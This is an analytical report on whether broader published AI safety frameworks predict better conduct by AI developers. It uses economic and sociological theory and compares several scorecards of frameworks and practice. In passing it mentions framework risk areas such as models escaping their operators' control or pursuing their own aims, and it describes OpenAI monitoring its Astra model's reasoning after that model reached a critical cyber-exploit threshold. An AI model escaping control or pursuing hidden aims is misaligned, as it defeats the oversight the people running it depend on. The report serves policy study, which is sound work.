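# Does a Broader Published Safety Framework Predict Better Conduct by AI Developers?

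## What safety frameworks promise and how conduct is measured

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include a model helping an amateur build a biological weapon, breaking into critical computer systems or escaping its operators' control. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of successive versions of these documents, describes what they have in common. The company defines the levels of capability it would regard as dangerous, commits to testing whether a model has reached one, and specifies what happens when it has.

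Some safety frameworks cover much more than others. An outsider might reasonably take a broad framework as a sign of a careful developer, and a regulator might want to require breadth for the same reason. No known study has directly tested whether broader frameworks are associated with better conduct, meaning what a developer does rather than what it says it will do. The available evidence comes from studies of related questions, and its relevance here depends on what each researcher counted as breadth and as conduct.

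### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

The idea of safety frameworks came in 2023 from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI followed with a trial version in December, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. Four days later, the UK and South Korea opened a summit on AI safety in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish their own frameworks and, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks. Four more companies signed later.

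Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a framework. Three of these frameworks existed before the Seoul promise, but the promise probably explains most of the others, since seven of the twelve first appeared in February 2025, when the next summit in the series was held in Paris.

The remaining signatories have published less. METR's index of company policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six that had published nothing by late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had released a policy for AI that runs on its devices. Two prominent Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, assessed nine leading companies in its July 2026 report card, the *AI Safety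 Index*. Four still had no framework: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). A comparison based on published frameworks therefore leaves out several of the companies whose conduct most needs explaining.

Most of this activity was voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In the European Union, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office.

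### One commitment, from test to response

Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". The central commitments in most frameworks have an if-then form. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, set out the ideal version, which they take from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It pairs an indicator of risk, such as a model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks, with an indicator of control, such as the share of harmful requests that the safeguards stop. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator has to meet its own threshold. If the company cannot achieve that, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

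OpenAI went through a looser version of this sequence with its Astra model in the summer of 2026. The risk area was cyberattack, for which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the lower threshold, High, until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the higher threshold, Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. One way a model can reach Critical is by finding and building working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that a system's defenders do not yet know about) in many well-protected real-world systems without human help.

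OpenAI had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. In early August it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it slowed work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August it described tighter security for its research environments and wider monitoring of its models' reasoning. The monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. After further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. It planned to release Astra but at first give only a group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

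OpenAI's response followed from a test result and a threshold, but the company made the judgement at every step. The threshold depends on how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they have to be, and the response depends on which safeguards count as sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, which recommends the safeguards, consists of OpenAI's own leaders. An outsider can check that OpenAI announced a threshold and then safeguards, but it is much harder to check that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that same month, so it may apply different wording to the next model than it applied to Astra.

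### What counts as breadth

A framework's breadth can mean the number of risk areas it covers, principles it affirms, or process elements it contains, such as audits, reporting lines and test schedules. A framework that scores high on one of these counts does not necessarily score high on the others.

The number of risk areas a framework covers is the most intuitive measure of its breadth but the least informative. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve published frameworks track two to four areas, usually chosen from cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. With such a narrow range, the count depends heavily on how each company groups its risks. xAI puts chemical, biological and cyber weapons together under "malicious use", while OpenAI lists cyberattack as a separate area. Google DeepMind reaches five partly because it separates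 a model's ability to speed up AI research from the danger that the model pursues its own aims. A company may also have a short list because it considered other risks and excluded them or because it never considered them, and most companies do not explain what they left out. Cohere, an exception, says it excludes autonomous self-replication, among other risks, because research into how likely such capabilities are to cause harm is still immature.

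Principles are harder to count, since the measured breadth of a single text can vary widely with the unit chosen. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, grouped under three principles: safety, security and trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators that could be scored.

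Process elements vary more. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies nine:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights, the numerical files that make up a trained model
- safeguards on deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- tests that draw out a model's full capability
- a schedule for those tests
- accountability arrangements
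- a procedure for updating the policy

The table shows the number of these elements and the number of risk areas, both counted from METR's December 2025 comparison. The dates come from Zhu's list of versions. Several companies have revised their frameworks since METR's comparison.

| Developer | First version | Risk areas | Process elements (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 3 | 9 |
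| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 5 | 9 |
| Naver | June 2024 | 2 | 5 |
| Magic | July 2024 | 4 | 7 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 2 | 9 |
| G42 | February 2025 | 2 | 9 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 3 | 9 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 3 | 8 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 2 | 6 |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 2 | 4 |
| NVIDIA | February 2025 | 4 | 5 |

Meta and G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, each cover only two risk areas but have all nine process elements. NVIDIA covers four risk areas but has only five process elements. Across the twelve companies, the correlation between the two counts is only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect positive correlation. Broader frameworks could therefore be associated with good conduct when breadth is measured by process elements but not when it is measured by risk areas, or the reverse.

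METR's list also records only whether an element is present. All twelve companies get credit for accountability, although by Stelling and colleagues' reading, seven of them do not mention internal audit.

### What counts as conduct

The most direct measure is follow-through, the share of a developer's own commitments for which there is evidence that it kept them. Its main flaw is that a company can score well by promising little. A developer that made four commitments and kept them all would score 100%, while one that made twenty and kept fifteen would score 75%, even though it kept nearly four times as many. This is a serious problem for a study of breadth, because every commitment a company adds is another one it can fail to keep. Companies with broad frameworks could score worse on follow-through even if they behaved better in every other respect. Vague wording also distorts the measure,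 since a company that promises only that it "may consider" something can't be caught breaking that promise.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal promises by scoring sixteen companies on the same White House commitments. But this means breadth does not vary in their data, so their scores cannot be used to test whether breadth predicts conduct. They gave a company one point on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done the thing, and zero otherwise, including when they found no documents. But the companies had not promised to publish such evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. A zero can therefore mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise without publishing the evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies in effect control their own scores.

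Asking the companies directly also has a weakness, because their answers may overstate what they have done. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Anthropic and xAI as having "substantially implemented" their frameworks, based on each company's survey answer. Yet xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a system card, the report on test results and safeguards that developers usually publish with a model. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a failure to do what xAI's framework said it would.

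A second approach judges a company's practice against an outside standard rather than against its own promises. The Future of Life Institute's index is the fullest current example. Seven experts read evidence on 37 indicators, from dangerous-capability tests to protection for whistleblowers, and grade each company in six domains. A company cannot raise its grade by promising less, but what it discloses can affect the grade. The institute says that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor transparency, that it has to take official company reports as truthful, and that only five of the nine companies answered its latest survey. One of the six domains also grades the framework itself, so some of any correlation between the overall grade and the framework's breadth is built in. The domains that concern practice therefore have to be examined separately.

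Incident counts record what went wrong, but they also rise with usage. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will turn up in more complaints and lawsuits than an equally safe one with few, so a fair comparison would need a rate per user or per task, which outsiders can seldom calculate. Counts also rise with candour, because a company that looked less hard for incidents or kept its findings private would have fewer on record. OpenAI, for example, publishes regular reports on malicious use of its models and released its own account of the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026.

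Many incidents in the index involve harms such as users' suicides and self-harm, whereas frameworks mostly address catastrophes that have not yet happened. A company could handle one kind of risk well and the other badly.

### Predicting conduct and causing it

Even with good measures of both, a correlation between breadth and conduct could help an outsider guess how a company behaves from how much its framework covers, but it would not by itself show that the same company would behave better after broadening its framework.

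If companies with large safety teams tend both to write broad frameworks and to test their models carefully, then breadth would predict careful testing, and an investor or customer could use that prediction. But a company without a safety team would not necessarily test more carefully after lengthening its list of risk areas. Social scientists call this a selection effect, meaning that better-behaved companies choose to publish more and publishing does not change their behavior. Such an effect is quite possible here because the first three companies to publish frameworks did so before the Seoul commitments called for them.

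An investor needs to know only whether a broader framework predicts better conduct, but a legislator who is thinking of making every developer cover more risk areas needs to know whether breadth causes better conduct. The legislator cannot safely rely on evidence of prediction alone, because once every developer has to publish a broad framework, publishing one no longer reveals whatever it did when it was a choice.

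Either claim is hard to establish with so few companies. With twelve frameworks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a real but moderate relationship would usually go undetected. Evidence of causation would have to come from another kind of study, such as one that tracks a company's practice before and after it broadened its framework and compares it with a similar company that didn't change its own. That requires a public record of what companies did and when. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, six months after making a commitment, on what they did to meet it, partly so that outsiders can tell whether they did anything they would not have done anyway.

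## Why a broader framework might or might not predict conduct

Theories that long predate AI safety frameworks give competing answers about whether a broader framework predicts better conduct. Signalling and voluntary-disclosure theory, from economics, predict that good performers publish more to distinguish themselves from bad performers. Legitimacy theory, from accounting research, predicts that companies under criticism publish more to repair their standing. The theory of decoupling, from sociology, predicts that a company's formal policy can differ from its daily work, in which case a framework's breadth would reveal little about conduct.

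### Signals and the cost of imitation

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can judge applicants whose ability they cannot see. Employers may take education as a sign of ability, but Spence showed that this works only if education takes able people less money, time or effort than it takes others. Otherwise everyone would get the same amount of education.

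In his example, less able workers produce 1 unit of value and more able workers produce 2. Each unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and a more able worker 0.5. Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A more able worker who gets 1.5 units spends 0.75 and keeps 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would earn without it. A less able worker would spend 1.5 and keep only 0.5, so they are better off without it. The employer can therefore infer ability perfectly from education, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

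In the same model, both kinds of worker can also end up with the same education. Suppose half of the workers are less able, and the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to everyone else. After its cost, the education leaves less able workers with 1.1 and more able workers with 1.3, so both get it. The employer can't use it to tell them apart, but anyone who skipped it would get only 1. Frameworks could become similarly uninformative, with developers publishing them mainly because it would look bad not to.

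A careless developer can add another risk area to its framework about as easily as a careful one, since either need only write a few more paragraphs. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) states that a signal separates good senders from bad ones only if a bad sender would lose at least as much by sending it as it would gain by passing for a good one. AI assistance can make imitation so easy that both kinds send the same signal. A developer writing a framework today can use such assistance and copy from a dozen published frameworks. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, concludes that a statement of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent unless the companies that make such statements reliably behave ethically. Rosenstock also points out that a company may not be able to afford expensive signals and still compete.

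A developer can still lose something by breaking a promise. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, classes public commitments to test AI models as "tying hands", meaning that the developer suffers political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down. Investment in test facilities is a different kind of signal, because the developer spends the money at the start.

Breaking a published promise could seriously damage a developer's reputation. Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, whereas a small group of AI developers publishes frameworks and models year after year. However, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which examines the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies, finds that the companies define safety, judge whether they have met their own standards and revise their commitments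 unilaterally. A developer risks little by making a promise that it can rewrite before having to keep it. The same paper notes that several companies have nonetheless delayed or restricted releases because of their own tests.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which deals with promises between states, gives a stricter test from game theory, under which others have reason to believe a commitment if keeping it will be rational when the time comes. A promise to pause work on a leading model would fail this test if a rival could take the market, unless breaking the promise would hurt the developer more than losing the market.

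Voluntary-disclosure theory concerns information that a company already has. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, which Richardson (2001) extends in *Discretionary Disclosure*, disclosure has a fixed cost, and a company discloses only if its news is good enough to justify that cost. In a simplified version, suppose companies' safety quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, disclosing subtracts 10 points from a company's payoff, and outsiders assume that any silent company has the average quality of all silent companies. A company with a quality of 20 gets 10 points either way, since disclosing gives it 20 minus 10 and staying silent gives it the average of 0 to 20. Every company above 20 therefore discloses. If disclosing subtracts 30 points instead, the cutoff rises to 60.

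If developers decided separately for each risk area whether to disclose, breadth would be a good sign, because they would report on the areas where they did well and stay silent on the others. But in Verrecchia's model, companies disclose truthfully. That assumption fits a system card, which reports tests the developer has run, better than a framework, which consists largely of promises about future tests and safeguards.

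### What an outsider learns from a broad list

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much the cost of imitation matters. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and 90% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones publish a broad list of risks. The chance that a developer with a broad list is careful is then:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%

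Seeing the list has raised the chance by only three percentage points. Now suppose that 60% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones accept a costly outside audit. Careless developers have more reason to refuse, since an auditor would probably find more wrong. The chance that a developer that accepts is careful is:

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 86%

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate that a signal's strength depends on the ratio between the rates for careful and careless developers. Fewer careful developers accept the audit than publish the list, but the audit is far more informative because careful developers are six times as likely as careless ones to accept it. If an outsider already knows that a developer has accepted the audit, and the two signals are otherwise unrelated, a broad list raises the chance that the developer is careful only from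 86% to 87%.

In this example, a missing list is more informative than a published one. Only 10% of careful developers lack a broad list, compared with 20% of careless ones, so a developer without one has a 33% chance of being careful. An outsider could reasonably use breadth to decide which developers to examine more closely, but not which ones to trust.

### Publishing more under criticism

Legitimacy theory assumes that companies need public acceptance to survive. Jupe (2005), in *Disclosures in Corporate Environmental Reports*, explains that the theory treats this as a social contract between a company and society, and that a company that appears to have broken the contract risks its survival. Jupe lists four responses from earlier work by Lindblom. The company can tell the public about real changes in its performance, change perceptions without changing its behaviour, draw attention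 to something else, or try to change what the public expects of it. After a security breach, an AI developer might announce better monitoring, publish a longer framework while working as before, talk about the medical uses of its models, or argue that no company can prevent every breach.

Companies with poor records need such responses most, so the theory reverses the prediction from economics. Heflin and Wallace (2017), in *The BP Oil Spill*, describe both predictions for environmental reporting. Good performers might disclose more to distinguish themselves, or poor performers might disclose more to appear concerned. Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, also treat these as competing predictions, and empirical studies have supported both. If 60% of careful AI developers and 90% of careless ones published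 a broad list, seeing one would lower the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to 40%.

A company that publishes more to protect its legitimacy may also be improving its conduct. Lindblom's first response involves real changes, and a company may broaden its framework after an incident that exposed a risk it had missed. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach. That timing is consistent with either repairing its image or fixing a weakness it had just discovered.

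Company size also complicates the comparison. Jupe notes that large companies face more social and political pressure than small ones and tend to disclose more. Large AI developers probably have more staff to write policy and more users, so framework breadth and incident counts could rise together even if neither affected the other.

### Policies that daily work does not follow

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, offer an explanation of why organisations adopt formal policies and then do not follow them. Governments, professions and the public come to expect organisations to have certain departments and procedures. Adopting these brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the organisation's work, but applying them strictly can interfere with that work. Organisations respond by decoupling, which means they keep the policy in public view, let staff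 work as they see fit, and avoid inspections that would expose the gap. They also make their goals vague or set goals for activity rather than results. Hospitals, in one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, aim to treat patients rather than to cure them. An AI developer would be doing something similar if it counted the safety tests it had run without asking whether they would have caught a dangerous model.

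Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper and differ in practice. If this is true of AI developers, the breadth of their frameworks will have little relation to their conduct. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, describes a similar pattern in AI ethics, where institutions in many countries have converged on the same principles but often fail to turn them into everyday practice. The study counts publishing principles as "ethics washing" only when the institution fails to put them into regular practice, so an outsider cannot identify it from the published text alone.

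Decoupling is easiest where outsiders cannot judge results. Meyer and Rowan observe that customers and governments can inspect a car but cannot so easily judge what a school has produced. Frameworks contain some commitments that outsiders can check, such as publishing a system card, and others that they cannot, such as making safeguards strong enough. If decoupling is common, we would expect developers to keep the checkable commitments more often.

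### Whether breadth changes the company itself

Breadth might also cause better conduct. Once a framework covers a risk area, someone at the company has to take responsibility for it, and that person has grounds to ask for a budget and a reason to run tests. If OpenAI's framework had not covered cyberattacks, Astra's test results would not have crossed any threshold, although the company might have slowed its work anyway.

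A written commitment also gives people something to cite. An engineer who wants to delay a launch can point to the company's policy, and outside critics can do the same, as Stelling and colleagues did over Grok 4's missing system card. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI governance inside companies, argues that individual employees can have considerable discretion and can narrow the gap between policy and practice by acting on commitments that were only symbolic. Meyer and Rowan similarly argued that people who publicly support an organisation's formal commitments also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. Even if a company adds a risk area to its framework for appearances, its staff might therefore come to take it seriously.

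On the other hand, a framework that covers many risk areas can leave too few people to test each one. Suppose a developer has twelve people testing for dangerous capabilities, and a reliable test of one risk area takes three people. If its framework covers four areas, it can test all of them reliably. If the framework covers twelve areas and one person works on each, it can't test any of them reliably, although the framework looks three times as broad.

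Whether a longer list of risk areas is worse depends on how much a small effort achieves in each area. If one person could find most of the serious problems in an area, light coverage of twelve areas might prevent more harm than thorough coverage of four. But if a shallow test would miss a dangerous capability and falsely reassure the company, the shorter list would be safer. A developer can avoid this tradeoff by hiring more testers as it adds risk areas, so an outsider would learn more from the number of people assigned to each area than from the list.

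Long lists can also contain requirements that do not fit together. Meyer and Rowan observed that organisations seeking support from many groups take on incompatible elements, then struggle to connect them to each other and to the organisation's work. A developer that added one risk area to satisfy a security agency and another to satisfy a consumer group could end up with a framework that nobody can carry out as a whole. In that case, broader frameworks would be more decoupled from practice.

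### Why more commitments mean more recorded breaches

Even if breadth had no effect on how a developer behaved, it would affect the developer's record. Suppose a developer makes n commitments and keeps each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it keeps them all is pⁿ, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − pⁿ. With p = 0.95, the results are:

- for 5 commitments, 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%
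- for 40 commitments, 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

The two developers are equally likely to keep any given commitment, but the one with the broader framework is almost four times as likely to have broken at least one. To reduce its chance of a breach to 23%, it would have to keep each commitment with a probability of about 99.4%, failing about one-eighth as often per commitment as the other developer.

Real breaches are not fully independent, since a developer that rushes one launch can break several commitments on testing and reporting at once. This clustering reduces the chance of at least one breach. In the extreme case, where a developer either keeps all its commitments or breaks all of them, that chance is 5% however many it makes. Clustering does not change the expected number of breaches, which is 0.25 for the developer with 5 commitments and 2 for the developer with 40.

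Follow-through corrects for this effect. Both developers can expect to score 95%, and breadth lowers that figure only if the added commitments are harder to keep. But chance affects the score more when a framework is short. If breaches are independent, the developer with 5 commitments has a 77% chance of a perfect score, compared with 13% for the developer with 40.

The exposure effect could also make some kinds of breadth a useful signal. A careless developer that kept each of 40 commitments with a probability of 0.8 would expect to breach 8, compared with 2 for the developer with a probability of 0.95. If outsiders could detect breaches and penalize them heavily, a long list of precise commitments would hurt the careless developer more, which is the condition Spence identified. Vague commitments would not have this effect, since outsiders can seldom show that a developer broke them.

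### Observations that would tell the theories apart

A positive correlation would fit both signalling theory and the view that broad frameworks improve conduct. The timing of changes and what happens afterwards would be more useful for telling them apart. The table lists what each account predicts.

| Account | Who has the broadest frameworks | When developers add risk areas | What happens to practice afterwards |
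|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling and voluntary disclosure | Careful developers, if imitation is costly | When they have good practice to show | Little changes, because the practice already existed |
| Legitimacy | Developers under the most criticism | After incidents or bad publicity | It may improve, or only the presentation may change |
| Decoupling | Breadth has little relation to conduct | When governments or peers come to expect it | Visible tasks change more than hidden ones |
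| Breadth improves conduct | No prediction | At any time | Staff and tests appear in the new area |
| Breadth dilutes effort | No prediction | At any time | Tests become shallower, including in older areas |

Signalling theory also predicts that careful and careless developers will differ more in whether they accept outside audits than in how many risks they list. When a developer adds risk areas to its framework after an incident, a researcher could check whether it also put staff and money into those areas, to distinguish learning from image repair. Researchers could also test legitimacy theory's prediction that developers announce additions to their frameworks more readily than deletions.

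Investors' reactions are harder to interpret. Heflin and Wallace point out that a poor performer may lose less market value after a disaster than a better performer that disclosed less, if investors cannot see through the poor performer's disclosures. A broad framework could therefore protect a developer's share price whether or not the developer was careful.

Legal requirements can help researchers tell whether publishing a framework causes better conduct or only predicts it. Suppose a developer published a framework only because California's Senate Bill 53 required it, and its testing then improved more than testing at similar developers that already had frameworks. The requirement would be a plausible cause, but researchers would still have to work out whether the improvement came from what the framework covered or from the legal duty to follow it.

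## Scores for frameworks compared with scores for practice

Three scorecards can be used to compare developers' frameworks with their conduct. SaferAI, a non-profit that researches AI risk management, scored the frameworks alone. Wang and colleagues scored companies on evidence that they had kept their White House commitments, and the Future of Life Institute graded both frameworks and practice. Companies with higher-scoring frameworks tend to have better records, but much of that relationship comes from the gap between three leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and the rest.

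### Scoring what frameworks contain

SaferAI's scores come from Stelling and colleagues, who read the twelve published frameworks as they stood in late 2025 and ignored everything else the companies had published. They used 65 criteria in four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification: which risks the company tracks, how it looks for unknown ones, and how it thinks each could lead to harm
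- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company accepts, and which thresholds follow from that
- risk treatment: security, safeguards and continued monitoring
- risk governance: who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company reports

A framework that did not mention a criterion scored 0% on it, one that barely acknowledged it scored 10%, and one that addressed it in moderate detail scored 50%. Firm promises scored higher than statements about what a company "may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

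The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately set their standard above what AI developers do now. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. Most developers could therefore improve their frameworks a great deal by using provisions that already exist.

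A high score shows only that a framework describes the right processes. A company could earn credit for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no dangerous model would cross it. A careful company that wrote little down would score badly. Stelling and colleagues also disclose a possible conflict of interest, because SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

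Of the four groups of criteria, risk identification is the closest to breadth, but only a fifth of its score depends on how well a framework covers known risks. Another fifth depends on whether the company justifies what it leaves out, a fifth on its search for unknown risks, and two-fifths on risk modelling, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm. The single criterion on coverage is therefore a better measure of breadth. Frameworks are scored on whether they cover cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, with extra credit for dividing loss of control into more specific dangers.

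Even on paper, a framework that scores well on risk identification may score poorly on risk treatment. A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same companies. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across the twelve frameworks, the rank correlation between risk identification and risk treatment is 0.43, and between risk identification and governance it is 0.34. With so few companies, neither figure is clearly different from zero.

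### Scoring whether companies kept their commitments

Wang and colleagues examined sixteen companies, using documents published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on all 30 indicators and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. If they had awarded points at random, at the study's average rate, they would have agreed about half the time. The whole team discussed each disagreement and settled on a score.

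The average company met 53% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI met 25, and Apple met four. Every company had reported on its models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising, but none met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

Companies scored lowest on security for model weights, although the study gives two averages for it. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues give 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. A table in the full version gives Palantir 100% on this commitment. One perfect score among sixteen companies adds 6.25 percentage points to the average, which would raise it from about 16.7%, or 17% when rounded, to 22.9%. The abstract therefore probably kept an older figure.

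The two versions also differ on some companies' overall scores. The text of the full version gives 83.3% for both Anthropic and Microsoft and 80.0% for Google, while the conference version gives 80.0% for Anthropic, 73.3% for Microsoft and 76.7% for Google. Both versions report an average of 74.4% for members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Only the conference figures reproduce that average, so they are the better ones to use in a comparison.

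These scores measure follow-through on the White House commitments, which overlap only partly with the companies' own frameworks. Both cover tests for dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights. The White House commitments also include training students and watermarking AI-generated images and audio, and companies that made no such content got the watermarking points automatically. So a company could do well on this scorecard and still break important promises in its own framework.

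The scoring was also generous to companies whose conduct was mixed. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

### The eight companies with both scores

The table shows both sets of scores for the eight companies that appear in both studies. Neither study compared its scores with the other's, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that future work examine how documented commitments relate to practice. The study of White House commitments scored Google as a whole, whereas SaferAI scored the framework of Google DeepMind, Google's AI division.

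| Company | White House follow-through | Overall framework score | Coverage of known risks | Risk identification | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 75% | 32% | 38% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 50% | 26% | 41% | 49% |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 75% | 22% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | 25% | 7% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | 25% | 11% | 23% | 21% |
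| Meta | 67% | 21% | 25% | 23% | 20% | 15% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% | 25% | 14% | 14% | 23% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | 10% | 7% | 12% | 7% |

To calculate the rank correlation between risk identification and follow-through, we rank the companies from 1 to 8 on each, with tied companies sharing the average of their ranks. Microsoft, for example, ranks 4 on follow-through and 7.5 on risk identification, a difference of 3.5. Squaring the differences for all eight companies and adding them up gives 24. The correlation is then:

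1 − (6 × 24) / (8 × (8² − 1)) = 1 − 144 / 504 ≈ 0.71

The next table gives the same calculation for other measures, with a small adjustment for ties. It also includes METR's counts of risk areas and process elements, the simplest measures of breadth.

| Measure of the framework | Rank correlation with follow-through | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.86 | 0.40 to 0.97 |
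| Risk identification | 0.71 | 0.01 to 0.94 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 0.77 | 0.15 to 0.96 |
| Risk treatment | 0.95 | 0.72 to 0.99 |
| Risk governance | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |
| Coverage of known risks (one criterion) | 0.90 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| METR's count of risk areas | 0.32 | −0.50 to 0.84 |
| METR's count of process elements | 0.84 | 0.32 to 0.97 |

All the correlations are positive, and some are high, but the intervals are too wide to show which measures predict conduct best. The correlation is 0.95 for a framework's safeguards and 0.71 for its list of risks, though the true value for both could easily be 0.85.

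The result depends on how breadth is measured. Counting risk areas gives a correlation of only 0.32, largely because NVIDIA has four areas and poor follow-through while OpenAI has three and the best follow-through. Using SaferAI's coverage criterion gives 0.90, because OpenAI earns points for dividing loss of control into several tracked dangers and NVIDIA earns few for its longer list. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could report almost any correlation from weak to very strong. The coverage criterion is the better measure in principle, since it does not depend on how a company groups its risks, but four of the eight companies have the same score on it, so it cannot distinguish among them.

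Without the three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the correlation between risk identification and follow-through falls from 0.71 to zero. Among the other five companies, Meta has the best score for identifying risks but only average follow-through, while Microsoft has one of the worst scores for identifying risks and the best follow-through. The correlation between risk treatment and follow-through stays above 0.9. Five companies are too few to establish that the two correlations differ, but risk identification scores do not help rank these five by follow-through.

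The correlation for risk identification depends heavily on Microsoft. It rises to 0.88 if Microsoft is left out, and falls to 0.48 if we use the company scores in the full version's text, which give Microsoft three more indicators.

### Later grades for tests and harms

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is more recent and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 from a wider range of sources, including news reports and a company survey. Its reviewers graded each domain against an absolute standard, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. For the domain on frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, but its own reviewers assigned the grades.

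No company did well overall. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The index lists OpenAI's overall grade as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives a C.

Two of the domains are useful measures of conduct. Risk assessment covers the tests that companies have run, and the institute explicitly excludes promises. Current harms includes performance on safety benchmarks, privacy protection, serious incidents and military use.

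| Company | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D- |
| xAI | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Across the nine companies, the grades for frameworks and current harms have a rank correlation of about 0.74, which falls to about 0.06 without the top three. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework, and they received a D- rather than an F in that domain partly because reviewers credited them for having safety teams. Yet both have better grades for current harms than Meta and xAI, which do have frameworks.

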